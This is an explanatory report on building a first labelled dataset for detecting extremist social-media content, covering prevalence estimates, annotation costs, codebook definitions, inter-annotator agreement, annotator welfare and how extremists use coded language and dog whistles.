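# Building a first labelled dataset of extremist social-media content, and why unsupervised methods mislead

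## What it means to train a classifier with no labelled examples

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items into categories fixed in advance. A spam filter, for example, sorts emails into "spam" and "not spam". Social-media companies and researchers use classifiers to look for extremist material in posts, images and links, because people cannot read everything that users publish. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) uses a snapshot of a single day on Twitter that contains 375 million public tweets and retweets.

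A classifier's target class is the kind of content it should find. Most classifiers learn to recognise this class from labelled examples, which are items somebody has already marked as belonging to it or not. A team that wants a classifier but has no labelled examples faces a cold start. It first needs a seed set, a small group of labelled examples from which further labelling can proceed. A seed set for spam is easy to build because most people receive plenty of spam and recognise it. Extremist content is harder because the posts are rare and readers often can't be sure whether a post is extremist.

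### How a classifier learns

The first step turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word, a text or an image, so that a computer can compare items. The list often contains several hundred numbers. A separate model, already trained on large amounts of text or pictures, produces these lists and gives similar items similar numbers. Two posts about the same football match will usually get similar lists even if they share few words.

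The simplest classifiers then multiply each number in the list by a weight, add up the results and convert the total to a score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x is the embedding, w the list of weights and b a constant. At the start the weights are arbitrary, so the scores are too. During training the program scores a labelled example, compares the score with the label (1 for the target class, 0 for everything else) and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over the whole training set, usually many times. Large neural networks chain together many steps of this sort, and image classifiers start from pixels instead of words, but in all of them the labels are the program's only source of information about what "extremist" means.

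Supervised learning trains a classifier on posts that people have read and labelled. Weakly supervised learning uses the same procedure with weak labels, which come from a rule or the post's source and are quick to produce but error-prone. For instance, a team might label every post from a notorious forum as extremist, even though many of them are about unrelated subjects such as video games. Unsupervised learning uses no labels. Its best-known form, clustering, groups items whose embeddings lie close together, and a person then has to work out what each group has in common. Nothing in that procedure refers to extremism, so the groups may just as easily reflect topic, language or slang, which is the main reason it works poorly on coded content.

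Precision and recall measure how well a classifier does. Suppose a collection of 100,000 posts contains 100 extremist ones, and the classifier flags 80 posts, of which 60 are extremist. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are extremist, is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Its recall, the share of extremist posts that it flagged, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Accuracy, the share of all posts labelled correctly, is useless here because a program that labels every post "not extremist" would be 99.9% accurate without finding any extremist posts.

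### How rare the target class is

Prevalence is the share of a collection that belongs to the target class. The only dependable way to measure it is to draw posts at random and have people read them. Few teams have done this at scale, because the work is tedious and nearly all the posts are harmless.

The Twitter study is the largest effort so far. Tonneau and colleagues drew 30,000 random tweets in each of eight languages from those posted on 21 September 2022, and three native speakers read each one. They counted a tweet as hateful if it attacked, or promoted violence against, a protected group defined by race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Of the 240,000 tweets, 706 (0.29%) were hateful, with rates ranging from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. Sixty (0.025%) were violent hate, meaning explicit calls for physical harm or extermination, or direct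 threats. The 30,000 English tweets contained 58 hateful tweets and one violent one.

The definition of hate speech affects measured prevalence as much as the platform does. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by an overlapping team, sampled the same day of Twitter as the later study but also counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate speech. Average prevalence was 0.7%. In German it was 1.0%, against 0.25% in the later study, but political targets made up as much as 66% of the German hate speech. Excluding them leaves roughly 0.34%, so the broader definition accounts for most of the gap.

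The share of violent posts also differs by platform. In *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025) hand-coded 30,000 posts for violence, mostly threats. They found it in only 0.12% of posts from Reddit's political forums, 0.73% on a forum for "incels" (a misogynist subculture of self-described involuntary celibates) and 1.56% on Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with the American right. They describe the selection as random only for Parler, so the other two figures are a little less reliable.

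Companies usually report violating content as a share of views rather than of posts. Hate speech made up about 0.05% of content views on Facebook in 2021, according to *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021). Views are the right unit for judging harm, because a widely seen post does more harm than one nobody sees, but someone building a training set needs the share of posts, since a viral post is still one example. Some violations are so rare that reviewers often find too few in a sample for a precise estimate, and Meta can then give only an upper limit, according to *Prevalence*, the company's explanation of its method.

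All of these figures concern hate or threats, and extremist content is narrower than hate speech under most working definitions. *Down the Rabbit Hole* (Govers, Feldman and colleagues, 2021), a review of 51 detection studies, found that official definitions of hate speech all describe speech that targets people for belonging to a protected group. Extremism involves an ideology or a movement. Snap's *Transparency Report Glossary*, for example, limits "terrorism and violent extremism" to support for violence in pursuit of an ideological goal, or for an organisation devoted to such violence. An ethnic slur in a quarrel over a parking space is hate speech but not extremism. Some extremist content is not hate speech, since a recruitment notice for an armed group may insult nobody, but the extremist category is generally smaller. In the second half of 2025, hate speech made up 0.00018% of views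 on Snapchat, and terrorism and violent extremism made up 0.00003%, a sixth as much (Snap, *Transparency Report*, 2026). Both figures are lower bounds, because Snap counts only content that users reported or its own systems caught.

The closest thing to a random-sample measurement of extremism itself comes from web pages. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, took 200,000 random documents from Dolma, an open collection of English text for training language models. They had each of four language models flag anything that met at least one of three definitions of extremism, then used a further model to check the flagged documents. Between 217 and 280 documents passed the check, depending on which model did the flagging, or 0.11% to 0.14% of the sample. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read thirty of these closely. Ten were extremist, and the others included six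 that were hate speech with no extremist narrative, four news articles and one text opposing extremism. If about a third of all the documents that passed are extremist, the prevalence of confirmed extremist documents is about 0.04%. That is only a rough guess because it rests on thirty texts, and any extremist documents that the first models missed would raise the figure.

None of this gives a firm prevalence for extremist posts on a general platform, but 0.1% is a reasonable working assumption. It lies between the Twitter figures for hate and for violent hate, and it may well be too high.

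### What reading at random would cost

A team that wants k positive examples has to read about k / p random posts, where p is the prevalence. For 500 positives at 0.1% prevalence, that is 500 / 0.001 = 500,000 posts. At 30 seconds per post, the reading takes roughly 4,200 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person.

| Prevalence | Comparable measurement | Posts to read for 500 positives | Hours at 30 seconds each |
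|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56% | Violent posts on Parler | 32,000 | 270 |
| 0.29% | Hateful tweets, eight-language average | 172,000 | 1,400 |
| 0.1% | Working assumption for extremist posts | 500,000 | 4,200 |
| 0.025% | Violent hateful tweets, eight-language average | 2,000,000 | 16,700 |

Thirty seconds is a modest allowance. When Tonneau and colleagues modelled the cost of moderation, they assumed a pace of 100 tweets an hour, or 36 seconds each, which they chose to overstate the effort. They also assumed that three people would check each tweet, which would raise the 4,200 hours to 12,500. At their rate of 20 dollars an hour for English-language moderators, that would cost about 250,000 dollars. The proportions were the same in their own annotation, where three readings of each of 240,000 tweets made 720,000 readings, or about a thousand for every hateful tweet found. Memes and linked websites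 take longer to check than tweets.

At 0.1% prevalence, a random batch of 1,000 posts contains one extremist post on average, and more than a third of such batches contain none. A team could spend a working day labelling a batch and have only examples of ordinary conversation to train on.

A target of 500 is probably not too ambitious. Chen and colleagues found 243 violent posts among their 30,000, and they regard that number as a serious limitation for training complex models. They trained a simple word-count classifier on the violent posts and an equal number of non-violent ones. It was right 73.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A couple of hundred positives therefore provided some signal, but the test was far easier than real use, where harmless posts outnumber violent ones by more than a hundred to one, which lowers precision.

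The table also shows that reading Parler instead of a general platform cuts the work by a factor of about fifteen. But the examples then come from a single community with its own vocabulary and enemies, so a classifier trained on them may learn to recognise that community rather than extremism.

### When the words do not settle the label

More money would not fully solve the problem of scarcity, because readers cannot always recognise an extremist post when they see one. Chen and colleagues give a post that reads "Hang the traitors" as an example of political violence. The person posting it may be threatening particular politicians, but the same words could come from a football fan joking about two players who have signed for a rival club, a critic quoting a movement's slogan to condemn it, or a local reporter repeating what a banner said at a demonstration. The critic's post is counter-speech,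 the usual term for posts that quote, report or oppose extremist content, and labelling it extremist would mistake opposition for support.

A classifier given only the text cannot learn to tell the four posts apart, because they have the same embedding and so always get the same score. A human reader given only the text does hardly better. The posts differ in their context: the conversation above the post, the picture attached to it, who wrote it and what else that person writes. Annotation projects often leave this context out. In the Twitter study of 2026, the annotators judged the text alone, although 57% of the tweets in the eight language samples were replies.

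Such cases are common in the part of the data that matters. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues examined neutral tweets that classifiers had scored as highly hateful. Many mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. In one, the user asked whether it was "the political scientist saying that Ukrainians are 'subhumans'". A substantial share, mostly replies, might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without the rest of the exchange. Mattheis read thirty web documents and could not decide on four because they concerned local politics outside Europe and the English-speaking world. The three coders on the violence project disagreed about 676 posts, nearly three times as many as they finally labelled violent.

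Ambiguity therefore makes the shortage of positive examples worse. Checking a candidate takes more than 30 seconds if someone has to open the thread, and some candidates never become usable examples. In a seed set with only a few hundred positives, forty jokes mislabelled as extremist are a large fraction of the positive examples the classifier learns from.

### Where the first labels can come from

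A team with no labelled examples can embed half a million posts, cluster them, and hope that the extremist content falls into a few groups that someone can name in an afternoon. This takes very little time or money, but it works only if extremist posts resemble one another more than they resemble everything else.

A team with no labelled examples can borrow labels that exist for some other reason, such as a community's reputation, a list of banned accounts, a set of keywords or user complaints. These labels are plentiful, but their quality varies widely, as Snap's figures for the second half of 2025 suggest. Users filed 303,137 reports of terrorism and violent extremism, and the company took 1,981 enforcement actions in that category in response. Some reports must have been duplicates, and others may have led to action under a different heading, but a team that treated every report as a positive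 label would train its classifier mostly on wrong labels.

A team can instead pay people who know the subject to read posts in context and label them using written rules. This produces the best labels, but few teams could afford to label half a million random posts this way, so in practice the team needs a way to choose which posts those people read.

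## Defining extremist content so that annotators can label it

A codebook is the set of written rules that annotators follow when they label posts. It has to turn an abstract idea into criteria they can check in a particular post. This is hard for extremism because governments and researchers do not agree on how to define it.

The UK government's *New definition of extremism* (2024) is a useful starting point because it comes with long notes on how to apply it. It defines extremism as the promotion of "an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance" with one of three aims: to destroy the fundamental rights and freedoms of others, to overturn or replace the UK's parliamentary democracy, or to create a "permissive environment" in which others can do either. The 2011 definition it replaced was "vocal or active opposition to fundamental British values", according to The Week's *UK tightens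 definition of extremism to counter right-wing Islamist extremists* (2024). ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, called its references to those values "unusably vague". The new wording is also open to interpretation. The government considers it narrower than the old one, while Middle East Eye, reporting that the present Labour government would adopt it, called it "expansive".

### Where extremism ends

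Toxic language is the broadest category neighbouring extremist content, covering anything rude, obscene or hurtful, whoever the target is. Hate speech is narrower because it has to target a protected group. One dataset definition collected in *SMARTER* (2025) adds that certain words alone are not enough to count as hate speech.

The UK definition of extremism requires an ideology and an aim, so a slur in a parking quarrel does not meet it. A polite post arguing that members of one religion should lose the right to vote does meet it, because the post promotes an intolerant ideology that aims to remove other people's rights. Such a post contains no slur and might pass a toxicity filter.

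Terrorism law covers much less than definitions of extremism do. The UK government says most extremist material in Britain is legal, and some neo-Nazi and Islamist groups operate lawfully. A minister told Parliament in June 2026 that there was "no explicit offence of extremism", Westminster Brief reported. Praise for a neo-Nazi group that is not banned is therefore extremist content but usually not terrorist content, and a team that relied on lists of banned organisations would miss it.

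The line between extremist content and radical but lawful opinion is the hardest to draw. The UK notes exclude simply holding a belief, as well as parties that seek constitutional change by democratic means. A post calling for a referendum on the monarchy is clearly lawful opinion and a post calling for armed men to close Parliament clearly isn't, but "Parliament has to go" could be either. People also disagree about how much ideology should matter. The Spectator's *What we get wrong about extremism* (2026) describes a leaked government review that proposed replacing the focus on "ideologies of concern" with a wide range of behaviours, including misogyny and spreading conspiracy theories. Ministers disowned the review within hours. A codebook based on it would have had a much larger target class.

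Counter-speech and news reports differ from extremist posts in the author's stance. In *Directed Social Regard*, Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues (2026) had four temporary workers use a slider from −1 to 1 to rate how far a text's author opposed or supported each person, group or topic in it. The workers also scored how harmful or helpful the author thought each person or group was. If the author supports somebody who does harm, the text may be justifying the harm. Strong opposition suggests condemnation, and a score near zero suggests a news report. The workers agreed well on opposition and support, scoring 0.91 where 1 is perfect agreement, although the researchers calculated this after removing scores that broke the instructions. It therefore seems realistic to have annotators label stance as a separate item.

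Satire is harder to label because the UK notes exclude lawful comedy, but extremists also publish propaganda as jokes. Annotators could label a joke by its target, though this rule would leave many jokes unclassified. Under it, a parody recruitment poster that makes the recruiters look ridiculous is counter-speech, while a cartoon that is funny only to people who already despise the group it shows is probably extremist.

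### How much the definition changes the result

Nikolaev and Mattheis, whose search of language-model training data supplied the prevalence estimate for web pages, also tested how much the definition matters. They ran the search with the UK definition and with definitions by two researchers, J.M. Berger and Alex Schmid. Berger defines extremism as the belief that a group's success or survival can never be separated from the need for hostile action against outsiders. Schmid's definition is a long list of traits, such as being antidemocratic, intolerant and willing to use any means. The table gives the results for Gemma 4, the model whose flagged documents Mattheis later read.

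| Definition | Flagged by Gemma 4, of 200,000 | Passed a second model's check | Extremist, of ten read closely | Hate speech only, of ten read closely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger | 301 | 176 | 2 | 4 |
| Schmid | 205 | 157 | 3 | 2 |
| UK government | 195 | 150 | 5 | 0 |

Berger's definition and the UK definition together produced 198 documents that passed the check, but only 128 came up under both, so about a third depended on which definition the model had. Schmid's definition and the UK definition overlapped more, sharing 135 of 172 documents.

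Ten texts per definition are too few to rank the definitions. Mattheis could not judge three of Schmid's ten or one of the UK's without more context, and if all four were extremist, the two definitions would tie at six extremist texts each. The number of documents flagged also depended heavily on the model. Llama 3.3 flagged 1,356 documents under Berger's definition, more than four times as many as Gemma 4 did. It flagged only 1,262 when the prompt allowed any of the three definitions, but that count should have been at least as high, because a document that meets Berger's definition meets at least one of the three.

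For the close reading, Mattheis used more concrete criteria than any of the definitions. Mattheis counted a text as extremist if it contained a known extremist narrative, promoted extremist actors or authors, or repeated an extremist conspiracy theory. One text did not clearly meet any of these criteria but tried to make extreme ideas seem normal, so Mattheis gave it its own category, "mainstreaming". Platforms often call such material borderline content. They leave it online but may attach a warning or show it to fewer people, as *Crowdsourcing the curation of the training set for harmful content classifiers* (2025) explains.

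The estimate of prevalence also depends on whether hate speech counts as extremist. Sixteen of the thirty texts were either extremist or hate speech, and Nikolaev and Mattheis use this broader class for their lower bound of one document in 2,000.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

If a codebook is clear, two people who apply it separately should give mostly the same labels. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of posts on which their labels match. With a rare target class it is always high, because both people leave nearly every post unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

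kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators read 1,000 posts. Each marks 20 as extremist, and 10 of these are the same posts. They agree on those 10 and on the 970 posts that neither marked, so observed agreement is 980 / 1,000 = 0.98. Each marks 2% of the posts, so by chance both would mark 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of them and both would leave 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604 unmarked. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.9608, and kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49. If the annotators had marked no posts in common, observed agreement would still have been 0.96, but kappa would have been slightly below zero.

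Tonneau and colleagues met this problem when they had annotators mark scams as well as hate in their Twitter data. Raw agreement on scams was above 97%, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more annotators, averaged only 0.25 across the languages. It was 0.50 for the main choice between hateful, offensive and neutral. By a common convention, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher values are "almost perfect".

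Kappa is imprecise in small samples. In *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026), two coders sorted 250 comments by type of content. Their raw agreement was 87% and their kappa was 0.62, with a margin of error from 0.47 to 0.75. If 0.1% of posts are extremist, a random sample of 250 would usually contain none, so a team has to check agreement on a sample with likely extremist posts added. Kappa would probably be lower on ordinary posts than on that sample.

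### Grades, unclear cases and the unit to label

A yes-or-no label is quick to assign and enough to train a simple classifier. Graded labels record more, such as whether a post expresses an extremist view or calls for violence. A team can merge grades into a yes or no later, but splitting a "yes" into grades requires reading the posts again.

Annotators agree less on fine distinctions. In *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026), two coders labelled Facebook and Telegram posts using a codebook with 26 categories of antisemitism. Kappa was about 0.72 on whether a post was antisemitic at all, but it exceeded 0.4 in only 16 of the 26 categories, partly because some categories had few examples. A first codebook can probably support only a handful of grades.

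The researchers developed that codebook in rounds. A language model suggested labels for 10,000 posts, an expert coded a selection by hand, and the researchers added some of the expert's examples to the codebook before the next round. Such revision is hard to avoid because annotators keep meeting unforeseen cases. *Ethical Scaling* (2022) opens with one from the Indian state of Kerala, where a right-wing group is outnumbered and communists often abuse it online. A fact-checker asked whether this counted as speech against a minority. The answer depends on whether "minority" refers to numbers or to power, so a codebook that uses the word should define it.

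Annotators also need an "unclear" option. Without one they have to guess, and the guess looks like any other label in the training data. Mattheis had a separate category for the four texts that lacked context. A team can leave such posts out of the first training set, or pass them to someone who knows the region or can see the rest of the conversation. The team should also record why a post was unclear, since missing context and a badly written rule need different fixes.

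The unit to label may be a passage, a post, a thread or an account. The codebook in *Leader-driven or Leaderless* (2025), a study of online hate communities, has annotators label one or more sentences while reading the sentences before and after them. Larger units tend to produce better agreement. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), kappa rose when the researchers compared labels for stretches of conversation instead of single comments, reaching 0.63 among experts and 0.54 among crowd workers. Some of this rise comes from how agreement is counted, since two people who mark different comments in the same conversation disagree about both comments but agree that the conversation contains something to mark.

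The UK definition treats intention as essential, which is a reason to label accounts rather than individual posts. Where the intention is unclear, officials look for a pattern, typically three or more instances of extreme behaviour within six months. That makes sense for deciding whether ministers should meet an organisation, but it suits a classifier of posts less well, because an account-level label would also cover unrelated posts such as holiday photographs. For a first dataset, the best compromise is probably to label each post but show annotators the thread and some of the account's recent posts.

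### Strict rules or personal judgement

Annotation guidelines can be prescriptive or descriptive, a distinction Paul Röttger and three colleagues set out in 2022. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply the rules regardless of their own views. This suits a team enforcing a fixed policy and makes labels more consistent, though a bad rule produces consistent mistakes. Descriptive guidelines leave room for annotators' own views, which suits a team that wants to know how differently people read the same post. But this makes it hard to tell a real difference of opinion from carelessness.

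Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Dataset Creation*, used both approaches for COUNTER, a dataset of about 7,800 posts in English, French and Arabic. A contractor searched Facebook, Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and 4chan for keywords related to political events and to extremist ideologies. The posts date from July 2015 to April 2023. Most of the English and French posts are far-right, most of the Arabic posts are jihadist, and a third category covers other radical content.

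The contractor labelled the posts prescriptively on two scales. The radicalisation scale has six levels:

1. no radicalisation
2. expressing radical views
3. using radical propaganda
4. association with radical groups
5. dehumanising others
6. calling for action against others

The second scale measures calls for action and has five levels, from "negative" to "very high". The radicalisation scale is awkward because its levels overlap. For example, a post that shares a banned group's video comparing migrants to rats fits levels 3, 4 and 5.

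Riabi and colleagues knew little about how the contractor had worked, so they had two trained linguists relabel 2,624 French posts and 921 English ones under descriptive guidelines. Both linguists were native French speakers, fluent in English. The table gives kappa for each pair of label sets and for all three together.

| Labels compared | French, radicalisation | French, call for action | English, radicalisation | English, call for action |
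|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguist 1 and linguist 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Linguist 1 and contractor | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Linguist 2 and contractor | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| All three (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

A kappa of 0.13 for calls to action in English is barely better than chance. The two linguists found the real English posts much cruder and more violent than the French ones, and it may be hard to tell a call for violence from abuse when nearly everything is violent. Their command of English doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low agreement, because when they labelled posts written by a language model, their kappas in English were 0.51 for radicalisation and 0.40 for calls to action, close to the French figures of 0.54 and 0.47. The generated posts sometimes relied heavily on stereotyped keywords, though, which may have made them easier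 to label in any language. Ordinary kappa also counts near misses as full disagreements, so on a graded scale it overstates how far apart annotators are.

Riabi and colleagues then measured how the disagreement affects a classifier. They trained it on one set of labels to predict the call-for-action level of French posts, and tested it against other sets. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each level and averages the results, on a scale from 0 to 100. MACE is a statistical method that estimates each annotator's reliability and uses it to choose the most likely label.

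| Labels used in training | Tested on contractor's labels | Tested on labels combined by MACE | Tested on majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's | 65.7 | 50.3 | 52.6 |
| Combined by MACE | 53.2 | 57.9 | 57.6 |
| Majority | 53.5 | 55.6 | 56.7 |
| All three kept as separate examples | 56.5 | 56.0 | 56.9 |

The classifier trained on the contractor's labels scored about 15 points lower when it was tested on the same posts with different labels. The combined sets also included the contractor's labels, so a test on the linguists' labels alone might have shown a larger drop. A team with only the contractor's labels could not have known how much of the 65.7 score came from learning one annotator's habits.

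The last row of the table supports keeping annotators' disagreements in the dataset. The classifier trained on every annotator's label scored about 56 on all three test sets. The classifier trained on the contractor's labels averaged roughly the same, so keeping all the labels did not improve the overall score, but it made the score depend much less on whose labels were in the test set. Storing each person's label takes almost no extra effort, and a team can still merge the labels later. It might, for example, remove posts automatically only where all the annotators agreed, and send the rest to a moderator.

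Graded labels also let Riabi and colleagues train a second kind of model, which treats the levels as points on a line. In English its macro-F1 was 56.2, compared with 64.6 for the ordinary classifier, but almost all its mistakes were between neighbouring levels. The ordinary classifier sometimes confused distant levels, which is a more serious mistake if a high score leads to a report to the police.

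### Experts and crowds

Experts know the narratives, organisations and in-jokes that mark a post as extremist, while non-experts cannot understand much of the coded language. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist in-group language, used annotators with PhD-level expertise, who followed detailed instructions after pilot rounds. Because such experts are scarce, each dataset had only one annotator, and nobody could check the labels against a second opinion. The posts dated from 2018 to 2024, and an expert who knows the current slang may misread older ones.

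Expertise does not remove disagreement either. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject experts, trained coders and crowd workers labelled the same 20 texts, half of them easy for language models to agree on and half difficult. On the easy texts, experts agreed with one another 93% of the time, trained coders did about as well, and crowd workers did substantially worse. Experts and coders agreed substantially less often on the difficult texts. Training may therefore provide much of the benefit of expertise, at least where a text has a fairly clear answer.

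Crowdsourced labelling is usually justified as cheap and quick, but it can also be defended as fair. *Towards a crowdsourced framework for online hate speech moderation* describes a project in which people from diverse backgrounds label tweets about Indian elections, so that the public can see where the standard for harmful content comes from. A similar argument applies to the communities that extremists target, although their members are closer to experts than to an anonymous crowd. They often know the local context best, and a European Union-funded project summarised by CORDIS stressed the need to involve them in labelling.

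In *FASCIST-O-METER* (2025), Garrido Veliz, Semmann and colleagues combined the two groups. They wrote guidelines for recognising neo-fascist posts in the American context, and political scientists reviewed the draft. A post had to fit a general definition of neo-fascism and contain at least one of nine talking points, such as celebrating the removal of a minority's rights or idealising organised political violence. The guidelines included seven examples and three counterexamples, each with a short explanation. Annotators could look up unfamiliar terms in two public glossaries and were to ignore any term that was in neither.

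The researchers drew 1,000 random posts from two far-right forums, Stormfront and Iron March, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label them in three batches, with three workers per post. They accepted only workers in the United States who had completed more than 5,000 tasks, and raised the required approval rate from 90% to 95% and then 98%. Before the last batch, they excluded anyone whose agreement score (kappa) was below 0.2. The workers labelled 611 posts neo-fascist and 389 not.

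Agreement was still low, and Garrido Veliz and colleagues call this the main challenge of the annotation. The counterexamples may partly explain it, because they were easy to tell apart from neo-fascism: a complaint about Republican politicians, a news item about a murder arrest and a complaint about McDonald's. The workers would have learned more from harder cases, such as a post that quotes a neo-fascist slogan to attack it, or a harsh but ordinary argument for lower immigration. The researchers also found wrong labels when they examined the classifiers' errors. They recommend working more closely with political scientists and possibly replacing the crowd workers with annotators they can talk to.

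A small team could start labelling before writing a codebook. Two people who know the subject would label a few hundred posts, discuss every disagreement, and write the codebook from those discussions. Other annotators could join once they reach a similar level of agreement on posts the first two have settled.

### Harm to annotators

Riabi and colleagues report that some of the COUNTER material was close to traumatising and affected their annotators' well-being. Their institution provided a mental health professional and support from its human resources department. It also assessed the effects through debriefing interviews and surveys as detailed as those for post-traumatic stress. The annotation took twelve person-months and cost 72,000 euros, excluding supervision and overheads.

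Friedman and colleagues obtained ethics approval specifically for the annotation and had each worker sign a consent form. The four workers earned 15 dollars an hour for about 20 hours a week over eight weeks, or roughly 9,600 dollars in total. They also met the researchers as a group to discuss difficult cases. Crowd work offers much less protection. Garrido Veliz and colleagues paid workers the federal minimum wage and warned them about the content, but had no direct contact with them and acknowledge that regular check-ups would have been better.

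Building a seed set increases annotators' exposure to disturbing material. Someone who reads random posts from a general platform sees perhaps one extremist post in a thousand, whereas the crowd workers on the neo-fascism project labelled six in ten posts as neo-fascist. Any method that finds likely positives faster also raises the share of disturbing posts that annotators read each hour, so a team should plan shorter shifts and more support for the stages when its search is working well.

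## Coded language and attempts to find it automatically

Coded language has an extremist meaning that is clear to insiders but is hidden from outsiders or can be denied to them. Even with a good codebook, annotators can mark a coded post as harmless because they don't know the code. Researchers have therefore tried to find codes automatically, usually by searching large collections of text for words used in unusual ways.

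### The kinds of coded language

The simplest codes are invented words. Members of incel forums call women "foids", and Ku Klux Klan members greet one another with "Kigy", short for "Klansman, I greet you". Outsiders may not understand such a word, but they can see that it isn't ordinary English.

A dog whistle is harder to notice because it is an ordinary expression with an innocent public meaning and a second meaning for a chosen audience. "Globalist", for example, can mean someone who favours international cooperation. *Who leads?* (Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues, 2025), a study of the word's use in Sweden, lists several hidden meanings, including an antisemitic reference to Jews.

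In a substitution, people agree to use an unrelated word in place of the one they mean. *Determining Code Words in Euphemistic Hate Speech Using Word Embedding Networks* (Magu and Luo, 2018) describes the best-known case. In late 2016, Google announced tools to moderate toxic content automatically, and users of the message board 4chan retaliated with "Operation Google". They replaced the names of ethnic groups with brand names, such as "Google" for Black people and "Skype" for Jews, and the practice spread to Twitter. These posts often make no sense if the word has its usual meaning, since a call for violence against "skypes" can't be about video calls. A sentence containing a dog whistle, by contrast, usually reads as a normal opinion.

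Numbers and emojis can also serve as codes. Neo-Nazis have used 88 for "Heil Hitler" for decades, because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. Such codes are hard to search for because 88 can also be a price, a birth year or a bus route.

Slang overlaps with coded language but doesn't have to hide anything. Much of the incel vocabulary in *IYKYK* simply marks the writer as a member of the group, and one example post uses it to recommend going to the gym.

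Readers can understand irony by recognising its tone, without any secret knowledge, but an ironic expression can become a code. When Swedes praised multiculturalism as enriching, opponents began to use "enrich" (*berika*) sarcastically for crime and destruction by immigrants. According to Boholm and colleagues, insiders now take the word to mean this.

Implicit hate is hostility expressed without slurs or open threats. Researchers often count coded language as one form of it, but much implicit hate uses no code. "Funny how the thefts started when that family moved in" is an example if the family belongs to a minority, and any neighbour would understand it. One way to tell coded from uncoded hate is to try replacing a word. Replacing the code word "skypes" with "Jews" makes a post openly hateful, but the remark about thefts contains no single word to replace, so a list of code words doesn't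 help to find it.

### One wording, two audiences

Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2025) open *Making FETCH! Happen* with a post from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The post promotes a petition to bar "dual citizens" from serving in government. Dual citizenship is an ordinary legal status, so most people would read this as a routine proposal about eligibility for office. Readers who know the old accusation that Jews are loyal to another country may read it as a proposal to exclude Jews. If anyone objects, whoever posted it can point to the literal meaning.

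This defence works because many other people use the phrase innocently, and its meaning depends on the speaker and the audience. The same petition in a newsletter for immigration lawyers would probably mean just what it says.

Boholm and colleagues reused a survey of Swedish citizens that offers a way to measure the difference. The survey asked its 900 participants to replace a suspected dog whistle in a sentence with other words that kept the meaning. Some replaced "re-migration" (*återvandring*) with words for a voluntary return, its public meaning, and others with words for deportation, its hidden meaning.

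Boholm and colleagues used the hidden-meaning answers to track how people in two online forums used each word. They averaged the embeddings of all the sentences containing the word in a given three-month period, and compared the result with the average embedding of those answers. They call the similarity the word's intensity:

intensity = 1 − arccos(s) / π

Here s is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. An intensity near 1 means people were using "re-migration" much as they would use "deportation". The measure describes a forum over a whole quarter, so it can't show what a single post means.

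### How codes spread and how fast people coin them

The two forums were Flashback, which has a strong anti-immigrant undercurrent, and Familjeliv, which is mostly about family life and parenting. The data run from 2010 to 2024. "Globalist" appeared about 48 times per million words on Flashback and 2.5 times on Familjeliv. Boholm and colleagues then tested whether past changes in intensity on one forum helped to predict changes on the other, beyond what the second forum's own history predicted. This is called Granger causality, but it shows only that one change tends to come before another.

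For "enrich" and "re-migration", changes on Flashback came three to nine months before changes on Familjeliv. The test failed for "globalist", and changes on Familjeliv did not predict changes on Flashback for any of the three words. The result for "enrich" is the most reliable, because "re-migration" was missing from Familjeliv in some quarters and the researchers filled the gaps with estimates. Two words are weak evidence for a general rule, and users of both forums may have been reacting to the same events at different speeds.

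de Kock and Hovy (2026) found mostly the opposite direction in *Triggered*, which compares weekly word counts on Stormfront, an incel forum and r/News, a mainstream Reddit forum. Of 17 statistically significant links, 11 ran from r/News to Stormfront and three ran the other way. But the words were mostly news vocabulary such as "protests" and "brutality". In-group words were generally too rare outside their own forum to test. Nine of the 17 statistical models also failed a check for leftover patterns in their errors. The two studies are compatible if extremists pick up topics from the news while their hidden meanings spread outwards, but this study offers no evidence about the second half of that.

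Nobody seems to have measured directly how fast extremists coin words, but users of incel forums clearly coin many. *Pathways to Radicalisation* (Talat, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 1,500 variants of the ending "-cel" on a single forum. An expert working on *IYKYK* confirmed 1,401 in-group words on the same forum; the equivalent number for Stormfront was 399. If users of the incel forum had coined all 1,401 in the seven years that the posts cover, they would have coined about four a week. This is only a rough guide, because some of the words are older and the expert checked only the highest-ranked candidates.

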